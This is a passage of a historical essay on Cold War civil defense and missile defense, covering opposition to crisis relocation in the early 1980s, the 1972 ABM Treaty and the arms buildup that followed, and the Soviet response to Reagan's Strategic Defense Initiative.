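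It might also have been hard to tell which side had started evacuating first. Turner expected the Soviet Union to move two million people an hour, and some officials at the meeting doubted that American intelligence would notice such a slow evacuation. The planners assumed that a tenth of American city dwellers would leave without being told to. Soviet observers could have mistaken these departures for an official evacuation and ordered their own, and Washington could then have ordered one in response. This danger would have existed to some extent even without a relocation plan, because frightened people could have driven out of the cities on their own.

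Ending an evacuation would have been awkward too. According to the study, neither country could probably have kept its people away from home for more than about a month. If the crisis continued, the government that sent its people home first would expose them to attack again and might appear to be giving in.

### Shovels, doctors and city councils

T. K. Jones, the former Boeing analyst of Soviet civil defense, had become a deputy undersecretary of defense under Reagan. He told Robert Scheer of the *Los Angeles Times* that "everybody's going to make it if there are enough shovels to go around". His advice was to dig a hole, cover it with a couple of doors and throw three feet of dirt on top. Jones was right that a thick layer of dirt gives good protection from fallout. But such a shelter would not have saved people near an explosion, and families would still have needed a way to get to it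 and food while they were there.

The newspaper published the interview in January 1982, and the remark did the program great harm. Scheer used it in the title of a book, *With Enough Shovels*, and a Senate subcommittee called Jones to testify. The Center for Defense Information printed it beside FEMA's assurance that the country could recover within "a relatively few years". Opponents could now show that the plan was absurd by quoting one of the officials responsible for nuclear forces.

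Doctors had already been making a more careful case. Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group founded in 1961 and revived in the late 1970s, held public meetings on what a nuclear bomb would do to the audience's own city. Its members argued that the burned and injured would far outnumber those the surviving hospitals could treat, so doctors could help only by preventing a war. Dissent's *The Lie of “Crisis Relocation”* claims that virtually the whole scientific and medical community had dismissed relocation. That is an exaggeration, since Teller and Wigner both strongly favored civil defense. The doctors had good reason to say that hospitals would be overwhelmed, but an evacuation might have meant far fewer patients.

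The plan for Cambridge, Massachusetts, was to send residents to Greenfield, a small town in the west of the state. In *The Civil Defense Solution*, a June 1982 article in Harvard's student newspaper, Garcia imagined a bomb turning Harvard Yard into a crater while some 100,000 people sat safely in bunkers far away. The city council had refused to take part in the planning in 1981, so residents could still drive west in a crisis, but without the city's help. Instead, the council had the city send households a booklet with the argument that the only real protection was for countries to give up their nuclear weapons.

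Portland, Oregon, had turned against civil defense much earlier. In a 1955 drill, more than 101,000 people and 29,000 vehicles left the center of the city in under an hour, and officials around the country praised the result. But eight years later, according to Trench Art's *How a Hipster City Planned to Survive Nuclear Armageddon*, Portland became the first American city to reject the national program, after most voters and key city lawmakers refused to keep paying for it.

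A local government could also accept the plan without being ready to carry it out. Steinmetz (1982), writing in a student newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, reported that a basic relocation plan for the area was being prepared, but that poor planning and facilities might leave most people to flee as best they could.

The number of places that refused is uncertain. The Center for Defense Information wrote in 1982 of "stiff resistance and outright rejection", but gave no names or numbers.

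Some opponents thought only that the plan would fail. The House Appropriations Committee, for example, said it wanted a stronger civil defense effort but did not believe crisis relocation would work. Others, including the Center for Defense Information, thought the plan would make war more likely, either because leaders would trust it or because an evacuation would frighten the Soviet Union. Cambridge's booklet was closer to the first view, though it concluded that countries should disarm.

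Critics of shelters in 1961 had trouble arguing both that shelters were useless and that they would tempt leaders to risk war, because a useless shelter can tempt a leader only if the leader believes it works. Critics of evacuation could more easily argue both that it would fail and that it would make war more likely, because even an evacuation that ended in traffic jams and hunger would have looked to Soviet leaders like preparation for war.

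### Congress and FEMA back away

Reagan asked for $252 million for the program's first year, and Congress gave him $147.8 million, a real increase of about 6 percent. The administration had wanted 70 percent.

FEMA responded by changing the plan. Under its new Integrated Emergency Management System, local officials would prepare for any emergency they might face, including tornadoes, chemical spills, accidents at nuclear power plants and nuclear attack. The system still included evacuation plans, but a town could now write one for a hurricane. The chairmen of two House subcommittees thought FEMA had changed little except the names. The Senate Armed Services Committee had the opposite worry and warned FEMA not to spend the money in ways incompatible with preparing for nuclear attack. Congress provided $169 million of the $253 million requested for fiscal 1984.

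By 1985 the government was proposing to cut civil defense funding to $119.1 million for the following year, less than half of what Reagan had first requested. The White House's *U.S. Civil Defense* (1987) kept the broader approach to emergencies, as long as it also helped prepare the country for an attack.

Crisis relocation did not make the public noticeably complacent. Before most people had heard much about it, surveys found that the public passively approved of it, though college-educated men in cities were the most opposed. The plan drew much more active opposition once officials had to name the town people would flee to and explain how they would live there. Those details helped people picture a nuclear war and made them doubt that anyone could manage one.

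The opposition had causes besides the plan itself. Reagan was also building more nuclear weapons, relations with the Soviet Union were very bad, and a large movement was campaigning for a freeze on nuclear arms. Many opponents of crisis relocation would have distrusted any civil defense program from that administration. The opposition also came from people who did not believe the plan would protect them, so it is weak evidence of how they would have felt about one that would.

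## Did banning missile defenses restrain the two sides? The ABM debate and the 1972 treaty

Civil defense stayed small in the United States because Congress and many local governments did not want to pay for it or take part in it, while missile defense stayed small largely because the United States and the Soviet Union limited it by treaty in 1972. Many of the treaty's supporters expected that once neither country could defend its cities, neither would need to keep adding warheads to get past the other's interceptors. But over the next eighteen years the Soviet Union roughly quadrupled its strategic warheads (those that could reach the other superpower's territory), and the United States nearly doubled its own.

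### Kosygin's defense of defenses

In February 1967 British ministers asked the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to consider a mutual halt to missile defense. The Soviet Union was already building a system around Moscow. American notes on the British record, in the U.S. Department of State's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), describe Kosygin as astounded by the request. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, had argued that offensive missiles cost less than defenses against them. Kosygin called this attitude "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what kind of philosophy looked for the cheapest way to kill people.

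Kosygin told the British that he fully understood the American argument that one side's defenses could prompt the other to build new offensive weapons. But he predicted that governments that gave up missile defense would spend the savings on offensive weapons.

President Johnson met Kosygin in Glassboro, New Jersey, that June and had McNamara make the case over lunch. McNamara proposed limiting both offensive and defensive weapons, according to Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*. Kosygin replied that he could agree only if the talks covered the whole arms race, which was close to what McNamara had just offered, but McNamara's comparison of costs shocked him. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that two days later Johnson told Kosygin the United States had held back from full deployment to leave time for talks. Johnson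 asked repeatedly when and where McNamara could meet Soviet officials, but Kosygin saw little prospect of progress while the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East were unsettled.

### McNamara's account of action and reaction

McNamara explained his reasoning to a group of editors in San Francisco on September 18, 1967. He said that a nuclear buildup by either side, or even a realistic possibility of one, necessarily triggers a reaction by the other (reprinted in Michael Krepon, *Action, Reaction*, Arms Control Wonk, 2014). He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon". If the United States built a heavy missile defense, the Soviet Union would have a strong motive to add enough missiles to cancel it out.

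The theory depends on governments planning for the worst. McNamara (1967), in the "Mutual Deterrence" speech, said that security requires assuming the worst plausible case. Missiles take years to build, so planners have to order them before they know how many interceptors the missiles will face or how well those interceptors will work. If both governments plan this way, both will probably buy too much. Krepon notes that McNamara himself told President Kennedy in 1962 that he would take the estimated requirement for strategic forces, double it and buy that.

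Fear of a first strike was also part of the argument. In a secret discussion of a $10 billion American system, McNamara estimated that if the United States struck first and the Soviet Union had done nothing to counter the system, about 70 million Soviet citizens would die, compared with only 15 million Americans. Soviet planners assumed that the United States might strike first, so they would have to add weapons until they could again kill some 80 million Americans. These estimates illustrate the ragged-retaliation argument, though McNamara used them to predict an arms race rather than a war.

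After making this case against missile defense, McNamara ended the speech by announcing a "thin" system, later named Sentinel, to protect the country from the few missiles China was expected to have. He admitted the grounds for it were marginal. According to the Office of the Historian, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had been the main promoters of missile defense. Time's *The ABM* attributes Johnson's decision at least as much to domestic politics as to foreign threats, and people joked that Sentinel was a defense against Republicans. A RAND expert quoted in Time's *The Missing Card* saw it as something to bargain with.

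### From Sentinel to Safeguard

Sentinel would have put nuclear-armed interceptors near large cities, and many residents objected. In March 1969 President Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which would mainly protect missile silos. The plan cut the number of sites from 17 to 12 and began with missile fields in North Dakota and Montana. Donald Brennan thought Safeguard was far too small.

Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, told a Senate subcommittee that Sentinel had been "potentially provocative" because it could have grown into a thick defense of American cities and could have looked like a system for stopping the Soviet missiles that survived an American surprise attack. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) quote this testimony in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that favors missile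 defense. The testimony is good evidence that the first-strike argument had reached the officials who chose the weapons.

Many scientists thought the defenses would not work. Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, physicists who had worked on nuclear weapons, made this case in *Scientific American* in March 1968. An attacker could surround its warheads with decoys and clouds of metal strips. It could also explode a warhead high in the atmosphere, where the electrically charged air would temporarily blind the defender's radars. These methods were cheap, and China could have them by the time Sentinel was ready. Garwin and Bethe also expected a thin system to create the illusion that an effective defense was possible, which would lead to demands for a thick one.

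Their doubts were mostly about defending cities. Time reported in 1969 that Bethe accepted the use of Sprint, a short-range interceptor, to guard missile silos. Sprint worked inside the atmosphere, where air resistance slows light decoys and exposes the real warheads. Bethe was much more critical of Spartan, the long-range interceptor meant to work in space.

Senator Edward Kennedy asked Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's former science adviser, to edit a book assessing the new plan. Their *ABM* (1969) argued that building either system would probably start another round of the arms race and make an agreement harder to reach. One contributor, the physicist Bernard Feld, expected the Soviet Union to respond with more missiles and probably more interceptors. Another, Mason Willrich, thought even a thin system might lead China to build missiles faster.

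### How many silos would survive?

If Safeguard was for protecting silos, its value depended on how much danger the silos were in. George Rathjens of MIT, a critic of the system, calculated that a quarter of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive an attack by the large force that the Pentagon feared the Soviet Union would have in the mid-1970s. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist known for his work at RAND, put the figure at about 5 percent. He said that Rathjens had overstated the strength of the silos, understated the power of the Soviet warheads, and ignored the Soviet Union's ability to replace missiles that failed on launch.

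Wohlstetter complained to the Operations Research Society of America. In 1971 its committee largely agreed with him about the calculations but took no position on whether to build Safeguard. The silo calculations did not settle that question. Even if only 50 Minuteman missiles survived, the United States would still have had 656 missiles on submarines, most of them at sea at any time. McNamara had estimated that 400 one-megaton weapons would kill more than a third of the Soviet population. A Soviet Union able to build enough warheads to destroy 95 percent of the silos could also probably have built a few hundred more to use up Safeguard's interceptors.

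On August 6, 1969, the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment by Margaret Chase Smith of Maine to stop spending on Safeguard. The tie was enough to defeat the amendment, and Vice President Spiro Agnew added a vote against. Safeguard survived, but Nixon could not count on Congress to pay for anything much larger.

### What the treaty allowed

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972. The U.S. Department of State (1972) described its main terms to the president:

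- Neither country could defend its whole territory or lay the base for doing so.
- Each could have two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, at least 1,300 kilometers apart.
- Each area could have no more than 100 interceptors and 100 launchers.
- Neither country could develop, test or deploy defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

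The treaty also limited radars. Large radars take years to build, so a country that already had them could have added interceptors quickly. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, where they would be less useful for guiding interceptors.

A 1974 protocol cut the number of areas each side could defend to one. The Soviet Union kept Moscow's defenses, and the United States kept its site at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The American site operated only from October 1975 to February 1976, when Congress stopped paying for it.

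According to the treaty's preamble, limiting defenses would help curb the race in offensive weapons and reduce the risk of nuclear war. A companion Interim Agreement limited the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and at sea, but not the number of warheads each missile could carry.

### Why the two governments signed

Fear of first strikes cannot explain all of these terms. If that had been the main concern, the negotiators would have had good reason to ban defenses of cities and allow many more interceptors around silos. Instead, they let each side keep a system it had already built or was building. The Soviet Union had interceptors around Moscow, and the United States was building a site at Grand Forks. The treaty stopped construction only at the second American site, in Montana.

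Technical doubt and cost probably mattered more to the Americans. Garwin later wrote that the United States would have built a highly effective and durable missile defense if it had been technically feasible. McNamara had told Congress in 1966 that the Soviet Union could offset American defenses for substantially less than those defenses would cost. By 1972 Nixon was also in a weak position in Congress, and Safeguard was more useful to him as a bargaining chip than as a system he might never finish.

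Soviet leaders had other motives. The *NAC ABM Briefing* (1967) reports that Soviet officials and scholars knew the Western argument that defenses were destabilizing and had published rebuttals to it. In a conversation published by the National Security Archive (1967), a Soviet diplomat indicated that the government in Moscow had debated the matter at length and that the military had objected. Trachtenberg and colleagues quote a 1973 CIA analysis that concluded the Soviet Union probably wanted to limit competition in a field where the United States was ahead and likely to increase its lead. If so, the American decision to start building defenses may have helped produce the agreement to limit them. That would count against the critics who thought Safeguard would get in the way of a treaty.

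America's allies had their own reasons to welcome the treaty. Yost (1982), in *Ballistic Missile Defense and the Atlantic Alliance*, reports that West Europeans had feared a "Fortress America" that would leave them exposed, much as John Foster Dulles had feared in 1957 that shelters would divide the alliance. Britain and France also had small nuclear forces that a large Soviet defense could have made useless. The Palme Commission, an international group that included several influential West European politicians, later warned that missile defenses would strengthen "the illusion that nuclear wars could be fought and survived". This fear that defenses would embolden leaders seems to have mattered less in the American debate of 1967 to 1972 than cost, technology and the arms race.

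### The warheads kept coming

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, testified in 1972 that the treaty reduced the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons, because missiles now had "a free ride to their targets". Herbert Scoville, a former arms control official, had written that if the United States halted its missile defense program, the Soviet Union would have little excuse for building more missile sites. The approximate numbers of strategic warheads went the other way:

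| | 1972 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,700 | 10,600 |
| Soviet Union | 2,500 | 10,300 |

The figures for 1990 follow the counting rules of the START treaty, which left out some of the weapons on bombers.

Most of the growth came from MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads and can aim each at a different target. The United States began deploying them in 1970 and eventually had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon submarine missiles with about ten each. Together they could strike about 6,600 targets, though the number of launchers had hardly changed. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s. Its 308 SS-18 missiles could carry ten warheads each, almost enough to aim three at every American missile silo.

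Trachtenberg and colleagues conclude that the action-reaction theory failed. They quote Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Colin Gray, a strategist who co-wrote *Victory Is Possible*, called the theory logical and reasonable but wrong, because it overlooked the domestic causes of the Soviet buildup. A 1995 study for the Pentagon supports Gray's explanation. It found that the Soviet Union responded to advances in American technology, but the number of weapons it built depended mainly on the needs of its arms industry.

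Trachtenberg and colleagues are right that Soviet restraint did not follow, but they overstate American restraint. They contrast the Soviet buildup with a total American stockpile that fell from about 28,000 warheads in the 1970s. That total includes short-range and air defense weapons, which the United States was retiring. Meanwhile, it was fitting MIRVs to its missiles, which increased the number of warheads that could reach the Soviet Union. A Soviet planner would have seen the American buildup continuing.

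Critics of missile defense had also made two predictions that people often treat as one. They said the Soviet Union would build more missiles if the United States built defenses, and would stop if the United States did not. The second prediction was wrong, but the first could still be true, because the Soviet Union might have built even more missiles in response to American defenses than it did without them.

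There is fairly good evidence for the first prediction, much of it from the Western side. In the mid-1960s the Pentagon sped up development of the Poseidon missile, partly as a precaution against a nationwide Soviet missile defense, which the Soviet Union never built. Britain spent nearly £1 billion between 1973 and 1980 on Chevaline, a secret program to get its submarine missiles past Soviet interceptors. The treaty was in force throughout, and Moscow was the only Soviet city with a missile defense. Yost infers that the British were also preparing for a better defense.

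### What followed the treaty's end

On December 13, 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the treaty. His administration wanted protection from countries such as North Korea. The withdrawal took effect six months later, and within days crews broke ground on a missile defense site in Alaska, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

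The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but had never entered into force. But Russia's deployed strategic warheads fell from more than 5,000 in 2002 to about 1,500 in 2018, as old Soviet missiles wore out and New START, a treaty signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550. The United States had only 44 long-range interceptors by then, so Russia hardly needed more warheads to overwhelm them.

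Russia also developed new weapons that could avoid interceptors, including a maneuvering glide vehicle and a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Vladimir Putin presented them in 2018 as an answer to the American withdrawal from the treaty. Robert Soofer, a Pentagon official quoted by Trachtenberg and colleagues, called such explanations false and said that Russia used them to influence allies and members of Congress. Putin and Soofer could both be partly right, since Russia may have had several reasons for building the weapons and publicized the one that made the United States look bad.

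*Deterrence Via Mutual Vulnerability?* (Payne 2022) argues that a modest defense would be useful even if Russia and China responded by building more missiles. The defense would be meant to defeat threats to fire only a few missiles, and a larger arsenal would not make those threats credible again. That may be true of a threat to fire two or three. But a country with more missiles could threaten to fire thirty, though an American president might still doubt that it would risk everything by doing so.

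New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic arsenals, expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier but promised to respect the limits. If the two arsenals now grow, it will be hard to tell how much of the growth is a response to missile defense, because the limits on offensive weapons are gone and China is adding warheads.

### Would there have been even more warheads without the treaty?

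Supporters of the treaty reply that the Soviet buildup would have been larger without it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the treaty with strengthening stability and helping make later reductions possible. In *Blundering into Disaster*, McNamara (1987) still called it a common misperception that the Soviet Union would expand its forces as fast as it could whatever the United States did. Krepon takes the more moderate view that the two countries always competed but were not always in step.

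The treaty could have affected the Soviet arsenal in two opposite ways. With no large American defense to overcome, the Soviet Union needed fewer warheads to be sure of destroying American cities. But it also had more money to spend on warheads, as Kosygin had predicted. William Odom, a former director of the National Security Agency, concluded from the comments of Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet defense official who had worked on arms control, that the second effect was larger, leaving the Soviet Union with considerably more offensive weapons than it would have had without the treaty. This testimony is useful, but it is one official's recollection, reported secondhand.

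The answer also depends on what the Soviet warheads were for. If Soviet leaders only wanted to be able to retaliate, 2,500 warheads were already plenty against undefended cities, and the treaty should have let them stop. If they wanted to destroy American missiles in their silos, they needed at least two warheads for each of about 1,000 silos, plus others for bomber bases and cities, whether or not the cities had defenses. In that case, a ban on city defenses would have removed only one of their reasons to build more. A large defense of the silos might have made them either give up on destroying the missiles or add thousands more warheads.

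Comparing the years before and after 1972 cannot distinguish these possibilities, because too much else was changing. Both countries were learning to make MIRVs, and the Interim Agreement limited the number of launchers, which gave them a reason to put more warheads on each missile. Soviet relations with China had become openly hostile. Soviet designers had also begun work on the SS-18 before the treaty, so the missile's deployment cannot simply have been a response to it.

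The treaty's supporters believe it prevented a larger buildup, which nobody could have observed because the Soviet Union never faced a heavily defended United States in those years. Warhead totals also cannot show whether the treaty made war less likely, which was its other purpose. The arsenals of the 1980s were enormous, but Glenn Kent and his colleagues found that they gave neither side much reason to strike first. Better evidence about the buildup would be Soviet planning papers from around 1970 showing how many warheads the General Staff wanted with and without a large American defense.

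## How the Soviet Union responded to the Strategic Defense Initiative

Soviet planning papers from around 1970 are scarce, but a good set survives from the 1980s. Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defense industry, kept decisions, memos and meeting notes that are now at the Hoover Institution. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) uses them to trace how Soviet officials reacted to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's proposed defense against Soviet missiles. No other case shows in as much detail how an adversary interpreted a missile defense.

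### Reagan's speech and Andropov's reply

In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (March 23, 1983), Reagan asked whether it would not be better to save lives than to avenge them. He called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", a task he expected to take decades. He promised to respect the ABM Treaty and denied seeking military superiority, but he conceded that defenses paired with offensive weapons "can be viewed as fostering an aggressive policy".

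The United States was going to keep offensive nuclear weapons alongside any missile defense for a long time. Reagan said that it would maintain its nuclear deterrent and modernize its strategic forces while the research went on. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004), 80 percent of his speech announcing the initiative was about the need to rearm.

Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, replied within days in the newspaper *Pravda*. Hartman, the American ambassador, reported to Washington in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that Andropov had accused the United States of wanting missile defense so that it could strike first and leave the Soviet Union unable to retaliate. Hartman thought the tone was the sharpest from the top Soviet leader for some time, though he attributed part of the sharpness to other quarrels.

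Andropov was making the ragged-retaliation argument, and American analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet interceptors. Podvig quotes a U.S. intelligence estimate from the period that Soviet leaders would have little confidence in their defenses against a full American attack but would value them against a weakened one. The United States was also making its missiles better at destroying Soviet forces, and was about to put missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory with very little warning. Andropov therefore had reason to suspect a plan for a first strike.

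In private, Soviet officials did much less about Reagan's proposal. Podvig found no sign that the leadership, the military or the defense industry had grasped the scale of the program in 1983. The commission that oversaw weapons production held about 20 meetings that summer, and none dealt with anything connected to the proposal. The United States did not formally establish SDI until January 1984, so Soviet officials did not yet have much to plan against.

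### Scientists, designers and generals

Evgeny Velikhov, a plasma physicist, led a commission of scientists, officers and industry officials that assessed the American plan. It concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons, such as lasers for destroying missiles, were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet designers had learned from their own laser program how hard such weapons were to build. The government had ended that program in 1978 because the lasers could not destroy warheads.

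The organizations that designed Soviet weapons had less reason to be skeptical. Yonas's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* quotes a Soviet analyst who remembered "zealots" enthusiastically welcoming SDI and expecting lavish government funding. The Soviet government usually built what the Americans were building, so an ambitious American program gave them a good argument for a Soviet one, whether or not they believed the American shield would work.

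Some generals feared that the Strategic Defense Initiative would produce offensive weapons. *The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick, 2008) shows that Soviet officials usually spoke of "space-strike weapons", because they thought a laser that could destroy a rising missile might also hit targets on the ground. Such an attack would come with almost no warning. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985, wrote to Reagan that June asking what difference it made whether a disarming first strike used ballistic missiles or lasers.

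Americans had hardly considered using missile defense weapons to attack targets on the ground, although Edward Teller had told Reagan in 1982 that beam weapons overhead could devastate large areas of enemy territory. In 1985 two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, calculated that lasers strong enough for missile defense could burn cities in minutes. Physicists from the National Academy of Sciences then advised the State Department that lasers would be inefficient at starting fires and ineffective against missile silos. They thought such weapons were feasible but made little sense for a country that already had nuclear missiles.

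The physicists were probably right, since the beams would have had to pass through clouds and the atmosphere. But their answer depended on what the United States would want to do, and Gorbachev had told Reagan that governments judge a weapon by its capabilities, not by public statements about its purpose. Reagan could only repeat that he had no such intention.

In secret, Soviet officials also described SDI as an offensive system, so the charge was not only propaganda. Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* includes four papers from Kataev's collection that officials wrote before Gorbachev met Reagan in October 1986. The longest paper quotes Reagan's concession about aggressive policy. It also argues that if both countries had defenses as well as missiles, a slight advantage in defense would destabilize the balance, which is close to what Glenn Kent found at RAND. However, much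 of the paper is questions and prepared answers, so officials may have written it to give Gorbachev arguments as well as to tell him what they believed.

Gorbachev himself wavered on SDI. In March 1986 he asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" but added that they could not simply disregard it.

### The Soviet version of SDI

On July 15, 1985, the Soviet government approved two large groups of projects. D-20 covered ground-based missile defenses, and SK-1000 covered space-based defenses and anti-satellite weapons. The government wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case the country decided to build a full defense, but it did not commit to deploying anything.

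Most of the important projects were older than Reagan's speech. Podvig's account of the weapons that went furthest, including some from outside the 1985 decision, shows how mixed their origins were:

| Project | Purpose | Origin | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-135 | Defend Moscow against missiles | Approved in 1978 | Entered trial service in 1989 |
| Skif | Attack satellites with a laser in orbit | Begun in 1976 | Work stopped in 1987 |
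| Kontakt | Attack satellites with a rocket fired from a fighter | Approved in 1984 to match an American weapon outside SDI | Never reached flight tests |
| IS-MU | Upgrade an existing satellite interceptor | Under way by 1984 | In service from 1991 to 1993 |
| Naryad-V | Launch satellite interceptors from missile silos | New in 1985 | One test flight in 1990 |
| Albatros | Glide warheads past missile defenses | Approved in 1987 | Glider tested in 1990 and revived later |

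SK-1000 also included nearly every Soviet launch vehicle and satellite program, as well as the Mir space station and the Soviet space shuttle. Officials probably included them because programs were easier to fund when presented as an answer to SDI. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much the Soviet Union spent because of Reagan. Podvig thinks SDI helped the industry to lobby for its projects, but he found no document directly linking SDI even to the 1984 decision to speed up Skif.

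### Reykjavik

Gorbachev went to Reykjavik hoping to surprise Reagan with large cuts in nuclear weapons. A long briefing paper estimated that the Soviet Union was four or five years behind in research on space-based defenses and about level in ground-based ones. It estimated that defenses in space would not be fully deployed until after 2010 and considered a perfect shield impossible. Even with several layers, the American system might in theory stop only 99 percent of warheads. The paper could still treat SDI as part of a plan for a first strike, since a leaky shield might stop most of the weakened retaliation that followed.

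At the Reykjavik meeting on October 11 and 12, 1986, Gorbachev offered to halve strategic weapons and remove medium-range missiles from Europe. In return he wanted both countries to keep to the ABM Treaty for ten years and to test space-based defenses only in laboratories. In the last hours Reagan said that eliminating all nuclear weapons would be fine with him, and Gorbachev agreed. But Reagan would not accept the limit on testing. According to Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, Gorbachev told Reagan, "It's laboratory or goodbye." They left with no agreement.

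The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* records Reagan's complaint that the Soviet Union had tied every kind of nuclear arms control to killing SDI. In the American notes published by the National Security Archive, Gorbachev says that his proposal would not undermine SDI, and Soviet spokesmen made the same claim afterward, according to the State Department's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*. Gorbachev's terms would have allowed ten years of research but no tests in space. Yonas believes that Reagan could have accepted them without giving up much, because SDI had few technical achievements and plenty of laboratory work left. His view is persuasive because he had helped plan the program, though Reagan's hard-line advisers feared that Congress would not fund research under such limits.

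It is harder to explain why Gorbachev gave up so much over a system his own experts did not expect for decades. Podvig (2013) argues that he wanted American help to restrain the Soviet defense industry, which told him that arms reductions were impossible while SDI continued. Yonas adds that Gorbachev must have been thinking about the coming launch of a Soviet space laser.

Podvig's explanation fits the programs of 1985, but it is an inference about Gorbachev's motives. The briefing paper gives a different reason for wanting a delay, which was to gain time for similar Soviet work and for countermeasures. The officials who wrote it had those aims, but Gorbachev may not have shared them. Yonas's addition is weaker because the launch was still seven months away.

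### The cheaper answer

Two days after the summit, the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, asked for faster work on ways to defeat an American missile defense. Soviet officials called the resulting plan an asymmetric response. The Soviet Union would improve its missiles to get past the American defense and prepare weapons to destroy the satellites it depended on, rather than build a similar defense of its own.

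A missile is easiest to see and hit while its engines are burning, so designers planned engines that would burn for a shorter time. They also proposed coatings to absorb a laser's heat and missiles that would spin so that a beam could not stay on one spot. Later in the flight, decoys and maneuvering warheads would confuse the defense. One design studied for the SS-18 missile would have replaced its single second stage with eight small ones, so that the defense would face eight targets much earlier.

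Podvig wrote in 2013 that, by Soviet estimates, countermeasures would cost no more than 5 percent as much as a Soviet SDI. His longer article compares only the group of projects that included the antisatellite weapons, which would have cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. These percentages are low partly because the programs used for comparison were so large, one of them including a space shuttle. He gives no total for changing the missiles, but this was probably affordable too, since designers could include most of the changes in the next generation of missiles, due in the mid-1990s. The Soviet Union never carried out the missile plans, which were for use if arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty.

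Some of the work long outlasted SDI. Russia tested the Albatros glider again in 2004 and presented it as a response to the newer American missile defense. The same work led to the glide vehicle that Putin announced in 2018.

### Untying the package

At the end of February 1987, Gorbachev dropped his demand that the United States limit SDI before the two countries could agree on medium-range missiles. That made possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the two countries signed in December.

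Some historians credit the change in Soviet policy to the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and spent nearly seven years in internal exile for his political activity. Soon after his release, he told a Moscow forum, with Gorbachev in the audience, that SDI should not hold up arms reductions. Westwick doubts that one newly released dissident could have changed national policy.

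Podvig gives more weight to the countermeasures in explaining the February decision. The government did not approve them until that August, so the finished plans cannot explain the decision. But a memo from late January described many of the same measures, so Soviet officials may already have known enough about them to take them into account.

Notes of the Politburo's February 26 discussion, published by the National Security Archive, suggest a more political motive. Gorbachev said that untying the package would make the biggest impression on public opinion abroad. He also worried that Reagan would use fruitless talks to gain time for SDI. He thought that holding up every agreement was a poor way to stop the program, not that the program was harmless.

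The change affected Soviet designers almost at once. They had built an 80-ton test version of the Skif spacecraft, but in February 1987 officials canceled the experiments that looked most like weapons tests. The Politburo barely allowed the launch. On May 15 the rocket worked, but a guidance error sent the spacecraft into the Pacific. By September work on its successor had stopped. The government had wanted the project in 1985 as a response to SDI, but by 1987 it embarrassed Gorbachev, who was asking the Americans to keep weapons out of space.

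At the Washington summit that December, Gorbachev told Reagan that he thought SDI was a waste of money but that Reagan could go ahead. But the Soviet Union kept linking SDI to cuts in strategic weapons until 1989. By then the United States had reduced its commitment to the program and turned from beam weapons to small interceptor rockets, which could not strike the ground.

### Did SDI embolden or restrain Moscow?

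Podvig concludes that SDI served mostly to "embolden" Soviet officials who saw security as confrontation and benefited from the arms race. The American program made their warnings more believable, so they became bolder in asking for money and opposing arms cuts. Critics of shelters had feared that a country would become bolder if it felt protected, but these officials did not feel better protected. Their reaction is closer to the critics' other fear, that one country's defenses would alarm its adversary.

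The alarm did not lead the Soviet Union to act recklessly. Neither Podvig nor Holloway describes any Soviet proposal to attack before the shield was ready, the danger Lewis Strauss raised about shelters in 1958. The reason may be that Soviet planners expected to have many years to respond. An adversary that expected a working defense within months might behave quite differently.

Soviet designers responded to SDI by starting work on missiles that were harder to stop, although its supporters had hoped that doubt about whether missiles would get through might discourage the Soviet Union from investing in them. Arms control later removed much of the reason to build the new missiles, so SDI affected Soviet plans more than the weapons the Soviet Union actually deployed.

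### Did SDI embolden Washington?

The United States had spent more than $60 billion on SDI by the end of the century without producing a working system, according to the Center for History and New Media. Reagan never had a shield to make him feel safe, so his conduct can show only how a leader acted when he expected protection in the distant future.

That expectation did not make Reagan more supportive of nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive (2016), when Gorbachev proposed in January 1986 to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, many American officials dismissed the proposal as propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it. Like Kahn in 1962, Reagan seems to have thought that defenses would make disarmament safer.

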